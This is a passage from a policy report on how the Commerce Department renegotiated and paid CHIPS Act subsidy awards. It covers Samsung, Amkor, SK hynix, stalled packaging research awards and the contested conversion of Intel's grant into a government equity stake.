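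The second Taylor fab is limited evidence of Lutnick's influence because Samsung had already included it in the $37 billion plan. Building it would fulfil the 2024 contract without bringing the subsidy share any closer to 4%.

Lutnick has since focused more on memory chips, Samsung's biggest chip business. In July 2026 he called for memory production in the United States, and in September he warned of tariffs. Samsung's CHIPS award for Texas funds logic chips, so the company could meet every milestone in the contract without making any memory in the United States.

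A tariff threatens far more of Samsung's business than the loss of its $4.745 billion award would. Samsung and SK hynix, also Korean, make most of the world's DRAM, largely in Asia, so a broad tariff would apply to a large part of what they sell to American customers. But the threat is weaker when chips are scarce. The value of global chip sales was 79% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. In such a market, the Korean companies could probably pass much of a tariff on to American buyers, whose only domestic alternative is Micron, and its new fabs aren't producing yet.

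Samsung's customers are the best explanation for what it is building in Taylor now. If it agreed to build a memory fab in the United States, where labor and construction cost more, tariffs would be the most likely reason. The award helps pay for the original plan, but its size and published terms haven't changed, so it can't explain much of what Samsung has decided since 2024.

Samsung could still easily pass the 4% test on paper. In 2022 it applied for Texas tax breaks on 11 possible fabs, nine in Taylor and two in Austin, that would have cost about $190 billion over two decades, but said it had no specific plans to build them. If it turned those applications into a public pledge, the subsidy share would fall to 2.5% before any further construction.

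### Amkor, SK hynix and Absolics

The advanced fabs in Arizona and Texas are of limited use if their chips have to go to Asia for packaging. Three companies with CHIPS awards are building packaging plants or plants that supply them.

Amkor, an Arizona company that packages chips for other firms, received an award of up to $407 million in December 2024 for a plant in Peoria, near TSMC's fabs. The award was about 20% of the roughly $2 billion Amkor planned to invest. In October 2025 the company raised its planned investment to $7 billion, which lowered the share to 5.8%. It would have to invest about $10.2 billion in total for the share to fall to 4%.

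Amkor's increase is large for the company's size, and it is easier to explain by demand than by the renegotiation. TSMC had just promised three more Arizona fabs, and Apple had signed up as Amkor's first and largest customer there. The Congressional Research Service does not count Amkor among the companies that raised their commitments. It does quote the city of Peoria, which attributed a change of site to market demands and "increased project scope". Another reason for the change, according to a media report, was that residents feared the city's water treatment system would not remove industrial chemicals from the plant's wastewater.

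The move coincided with a delay in the start of production from 2027 to 2028. The move probably also required a change to the contract. GAO describes an amendment that let an unnamed company move its project to another parcel in the same state, which is consistent with Amkor's move.

SK hynix is the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory. Its award provides up to $458 million in direct funding, according to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Awards*. The Congressional Research Service gives a total of $958 million, which implies another $500 million in loans. SK hynix planned to invest about $3.87 billion in a packaging plant and research center in West Lafayette, Indiana, so the direct funding was 11.8% of the planned investment. For the same funding to equal 4%, the company would have to invest about $11.5 billion. It held a construction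 ceremony in August 2026, about 20 months after the final award.

The Indiana plant will stack and package memory chips that SK hynix makes in Asia. The plant therefore only partly meets Lutnick's call for American memory production, and SK hynix faces much the same tariff threat as Samsung.

Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean materials company SKC, has the smallest of the three awards, up to $75 million. The money is for a factory in Covington, Georgia, that makes glass substrates, the bases on which several chips sit and connect to each other. Most substrates today are made of organic material, but glass can be flatter and hold finer wiring.

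By July 2026, none of the three companies had announced a change to the size of its award, and no detailed account of any talks with Commerce had become public.

### Three stalled research awards

Absolics also had a research award potentially larger than its factory award. In November 2024 CHIPS for America (2024) named it one of three expected recipients of up to $100 million each for work on advanced substrates. The others were Arizona State University and Applied Materials, a California chip equipment maker. Commerce signed all three awards in January 2025, in the last weeks of Biden's term.

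In May 2025 officials began considering how to align the awards with the new administration's priorities. GAO describes what happened next without saying which recipient was which. One had received about $11.3 million for milestones it completed through April 2025. It kept completing milestones until February 2026 but was not paid for them, and then stopped work. Commerce terminated another award in April 2026 before paying anything. The remaining recipient had also received no money.

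In mid-July 2026 Commerce was still deciding whether to amend or cancel the two surviving awards. If it cancels them, the recipients can reapply under the new research program, but they may not be selected. GAO recommended that Commerce either make a timely decision or produce a plan for meeting its legal duty to run a packaging research program. Commerce agreed and told GAO it was talking to the recipients.

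These are research contracts, so they don't show that Commerce treated the factory awards in the same way. But Commerce halted the first recipient's project without canceling its award, by stopping payments for about ten months.

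## What changed in the contracts and what was paid

Commerce made most of its changes to CHIPS contracts without announcing them. The fullest account is GAO's August 2026 audit. GAO staff read the awards, amendments and payment records, and interviewed Commerce officials. The audit covers amendments and payments through April 2026 and new awards up to 15 July, so GlobalFoundries' October deal came too late to be included.

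GAO found that Commerce had amended the awards of 14 companies since January 2025. Nineteen companies held awards in July 2025, so at least five of them had not changed their contracts by April 2026.

### Mostly small changes

Amendments for nine companies changed the terms on workforce programs. They removed requirements to provide childcare for employees, let companies move money between training activities more freely, and specified when companies had to report progress. Dropping the childcare rule, one of the White House's early complaints, reduces the companies' obligations but doesn't increase the number of factories built.

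Two companies changed their milestone dates. One, probably Micron, gained two years on two projects and added a third. The other added a milestone and moved the expected dates of later ones, but its due dates and final completion date stayed the same.

Two companies agreed to give the government equity. Intel gave shares, and another company gave a warrant, which is a right to buy its shares later at a set price. GAO did not name the second company or state the size of its warrant because the information is proprietary.

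Commerce also removed upside sharing from two projects and revised it for a third. Removing the clause after the award has been set can favor a company that won a large award by forecasting low profits and then earns far more, because it keeps both the excess profit and the oversized award. Chip sales have also surged since Biden's officials wrote these clauses, so a claim on chipmakers' profits is now worth more.

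GAO does not name the companies that own these projects. They may be Intel's, since its amendment ended profit sharing and the government received shares instead. If they belong to another company, the public does not know what Commerce got in return.

### Were all the deals getting better?

Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that all the deals were getting better, but a year later there was little evidence of that. Of the amendments GAO describes, only three clearly gave the government something more: Intel's shares, the unnamed company's warrant and the project that Micron probably added. Most of the others relaxed conditions or adjusted plans. Lutnick may have been describing talks still under way, but few of them seem to have produced a better contract by April 2026.

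The Congressional Research Service's search of public records is consistent with this. It found no rescinded or reduced awards and only two companies below 4%. But the search relied on Commerce's public list of awards, which can be out of date. On 6 August, NIST still listed an award to the German company Bosch as "proposed", although GAO had counted it as final by 15 July.

However, GAO's totals make a large unannounced cut unlikely. The original awards came to $30.7 billion. Micron's increase and the awards Commerce made between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 add about $1 billion, matching GAO's $31.7 billion total. Commerce could have cut a small award without the change showing in these rounded figures, but not an award the size of Samsung's.

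Lutnick also said that the only deals not getting done were deals that should never have existed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 12 companies still waiting for a final award in June 2026 had all held preliminary terms for more than a year. Every company that received a final award under Biden had done so within a year of its preliminary terms. GAO reported that two of the 12, Bosch and the power-chip maker Powerex, had final awards by mid-July for the same amounts as in their preliminary terms, $225 million and $3 million respectively.

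That leaves ten companies with preliminary terms worth up to about $1.3 billion. More than half of this is for Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide chips. Commerce may have decided against some of these projects, but it had not publicly canceled any of them by July.

### How Intel's award became shares

Intel, which designs and makes processors, had the largest direct funding award, up to $7.865 billion for six projects. It was also due about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program funded by the CHIPS Act to secure a supply of advanced chips for the military. By August 2025, Commerce had paid Intel $2.2 billion of the main award.

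In early August Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. The two met at the White House on 11 August. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes court documents, reported by WIRED, on what followed. David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary given to Intel's directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but warned that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. According to the board's minutes, the directors did not find the terms attractive as they stood. They approved the deal two days later.

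These documents are the clearest evidence of how Commerce got a company to reopen a binding contract. Shapiro also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel badly needed customers for its factories, so that support may have mattered more to it than the grant.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 22 August, sets out the agreement. The government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the main award promptly, and the $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave as Intel met that program's terms. In return, Intel would issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for an average of about $20.50 each, less than they were worth. Trump put their value at about $11 billion, roughly $2 billion more than the funding.

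Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If the government never pays some of that money, it still gets half of the shares tied to the unpaid amount without paying for them. The government also received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. According to the Congressional Research Service, Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was intended to discourage Intel from selling that business.

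Intel and Commerce then amended the award. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the amendment removed the remaining milestones, the profit-sharing clause and any workforce requirements not imposed by law. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and Commerce paid the remaining $5.695 billion the same day.

Under the new terms, a project counts as complete once Intel has spent the full award on eligible costs. Commerce therefore considered all six projects complete as soon as it signed the amendment, and GAO found that Intel no longer has to report on the old milestones. One of the subsidized fabs, in New Albany, Ohio, was not due to open until 2030. A month before the amendment, Intel had said it might cancel that fab if it could not find more customers.

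### The argument over the deal

The administration's supporters argued that taxpayers should get something for their money. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said the choice was between giving Intel a $9 billion handout and taking shares that the government could sell once the company recovered (WYSU, 2025).

GAO valued the government's Intel shares at about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, five times the $8.9 billion in funding. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the stake at about $61 billion at its peak on 22 June and about $24 billion on 6 November. Even at the November price, the government was far better off financially than it would have been under the old award, which gave it no shares.

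These gains are still unrealized, and the figures count all 433.3 million shares, including those placed in escrow. The government could not sell any shares for the first year. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell the released shares, but only through offerings spread among many investors.

Some on the left also supported taking equity. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had proposed amending the CHIPS Act to require every recipient to give the Treasury warrants, shares or debt. Sanders welcomed the Intel deal, according to Portside. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told Semafor that he could understand taking warrants, but that owning shares outright moved the country toward nationalizing businesses.

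Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped write the law, also opposed the Intel stake. "The intent was not for this to happen under the law," he said, according to Denver Gazette's *Todd Young says Trump’s federal Intel stake violates the CHIPS Act* (2025). Fox Business' *Republicans clash over Trump's Intel stake* reported that congressional Republicans were split. The failure of the Sanders and Warren amendment, which would have required equity, gives Young some support. It doesn't settle whether the deal was legal, because declining to require equity is different from forbidding it.

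Another objection, made by the think tank ITIF in *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), is that taking equity defeats the purpose of the grants, which Congress created to close the cost gap between building chips in the United States and building them elsewhere. A grant does this by paying part of the cost of a factory. If the company has to hand over shares of equal value, it has only raised money from a new investor, and the factory is as expensive as before. Intel similarly warned its investors that it would lose the lower operating costs that grants make possible.

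One reply, though the evidence for it is weak, is that Intel didn't need the subsidy, so the original award was a windfall and the government was right to ask for something in return. Tan said "I don't need the grant" in a Commerce Department video, according to Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025). But he had just agreed to the deal, and the department was the other party to it.

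The most serious objection is that Commerce gave up most of its leverage over construction. The American Prospect (2025) pointed out that the agreement released Intel from its obligations under the award as far as the law allowed. Commerce can no longer withhold money if a fab is late, because it has already paid all of it. The shares give the government little leverage in its place, since it must vote them as Intel's board recommends in most cases. Owning them also gives the government a financial interest that could conflict with the purpose of the CHIPS Act. If the Ohio fab looked unprofitable, canceling it might raise the value of the government's stake.

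The administration could answer that Intel had already spent more than enough to earn the award, and that the warrant helps keep its factories under American control. Intel still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on using the award for dividends or share buybacks, and it may have to repay money if it breaks them. But none of this obliges Intel to finish a particular fab, which the milestones had encouraged it to do. Intel was still building in Ohio by choice in June 2026.

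### The legal challenge

Intel warned investors in August 2025 that the courts, Congress or the executive branch could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". Companies list even remote risks in such notices to protect themselves, so the warning is not an admission that the deal was illegal, but someone did sue over the deal.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued Lutnick, Commerce and Intel's directors on the company's behalf in a Delaware state court in March. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) argues that the government's acquisition of its Intel stake was illegal and amounted to extortion. Commerce moved the case to federal court on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

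Intel has asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. That is hard to reconcile with Shapiro's warning, but both could be true if Commerce refused to discuss the size of the stake and conceded other points. The court has scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026.

### What Commerce has paid

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the direct funding it had awarded. Intel received most of it.

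| | Direct funding awarded | Paid by April 2026 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.865 billion | $7.865 billion | 100% |
| All other companies | $23.3 billion | $5.2 billion | 22% |
| Total | $31.2 billion | $13.1 billion | 42% |

Payments totaled $4.3 billion by late January 2025. Almost two thirds of the increase over the next 15 months came from one payment to Intel in August 2025. The other companies together received at most $3.1 billion in that period.

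The milestone schedules explain much of the 22% figure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Commerce was withholding money. Excluding Intel, GAO counted 24 milestones that companies had completed and been paid for, and 125 that were still in progress. Most of the 125 had not reached their expected completion date. Nine were past it, but none of the 125 had reached the due date in the contract. Some milestones are not due until 2033, so Commerce would have paid only part of the money by now under any administration.

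Commerce also did not pay much less than it owed for finished work. Of the 24 payments, 18 matched the contract, one was $9 million higher, and five were lower by an average of $15.4 million. GAO accepted that such differences can be valid when costs have changed. The audit can't rule out some delay, however, because these figures cover only payments that went through and would omit a request that sat with officials for months.

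### Newer awards and canceled research

Commerce has found it easier to get equity from companies that did not already have a contract. GAO reports that three of the five companies that received manufacturing awards between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 provided equity. USA Rare Earth, which is developing a mine and magnet factories, gave shares worth $277 million for $277 million in direct funding, plus warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. GAO withheld the details for the other two, Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements, as proprietary. It mentions no equity from Bosch or Powerex, which both already had preliminary terms from the Biden administration.

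Lutnick's 4% test is of little use when a company gives the government shares worth as much as its award. USA Rare Earth's direct funding works more like an investment than a subsidy, no matter how much of the project it covers.

Commerce has been much harsher with research awards, canceling $7.8 billion of them. Most of that, $7.4 billion, was for Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a national semiconductor research center. Commerce declared the agreement void in August 2025 after the Justice Department concluded that Natcast had been created illegally. Commerce also ended a $285 million award for another research institute because the work did not fit the administration's priorities. There is no public sign that it has canceled a signed award for a factory.

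The Commerce Department has since used the research money to invest in companies. By mid-July 2026 it had made three new research awards worth $900 million, all in return for equity. In October it signed letters of intent with four more companies for up to $389 million, mostly for research on power chips, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). The letters are preliminary, and the department still has to negotiate the final awards.
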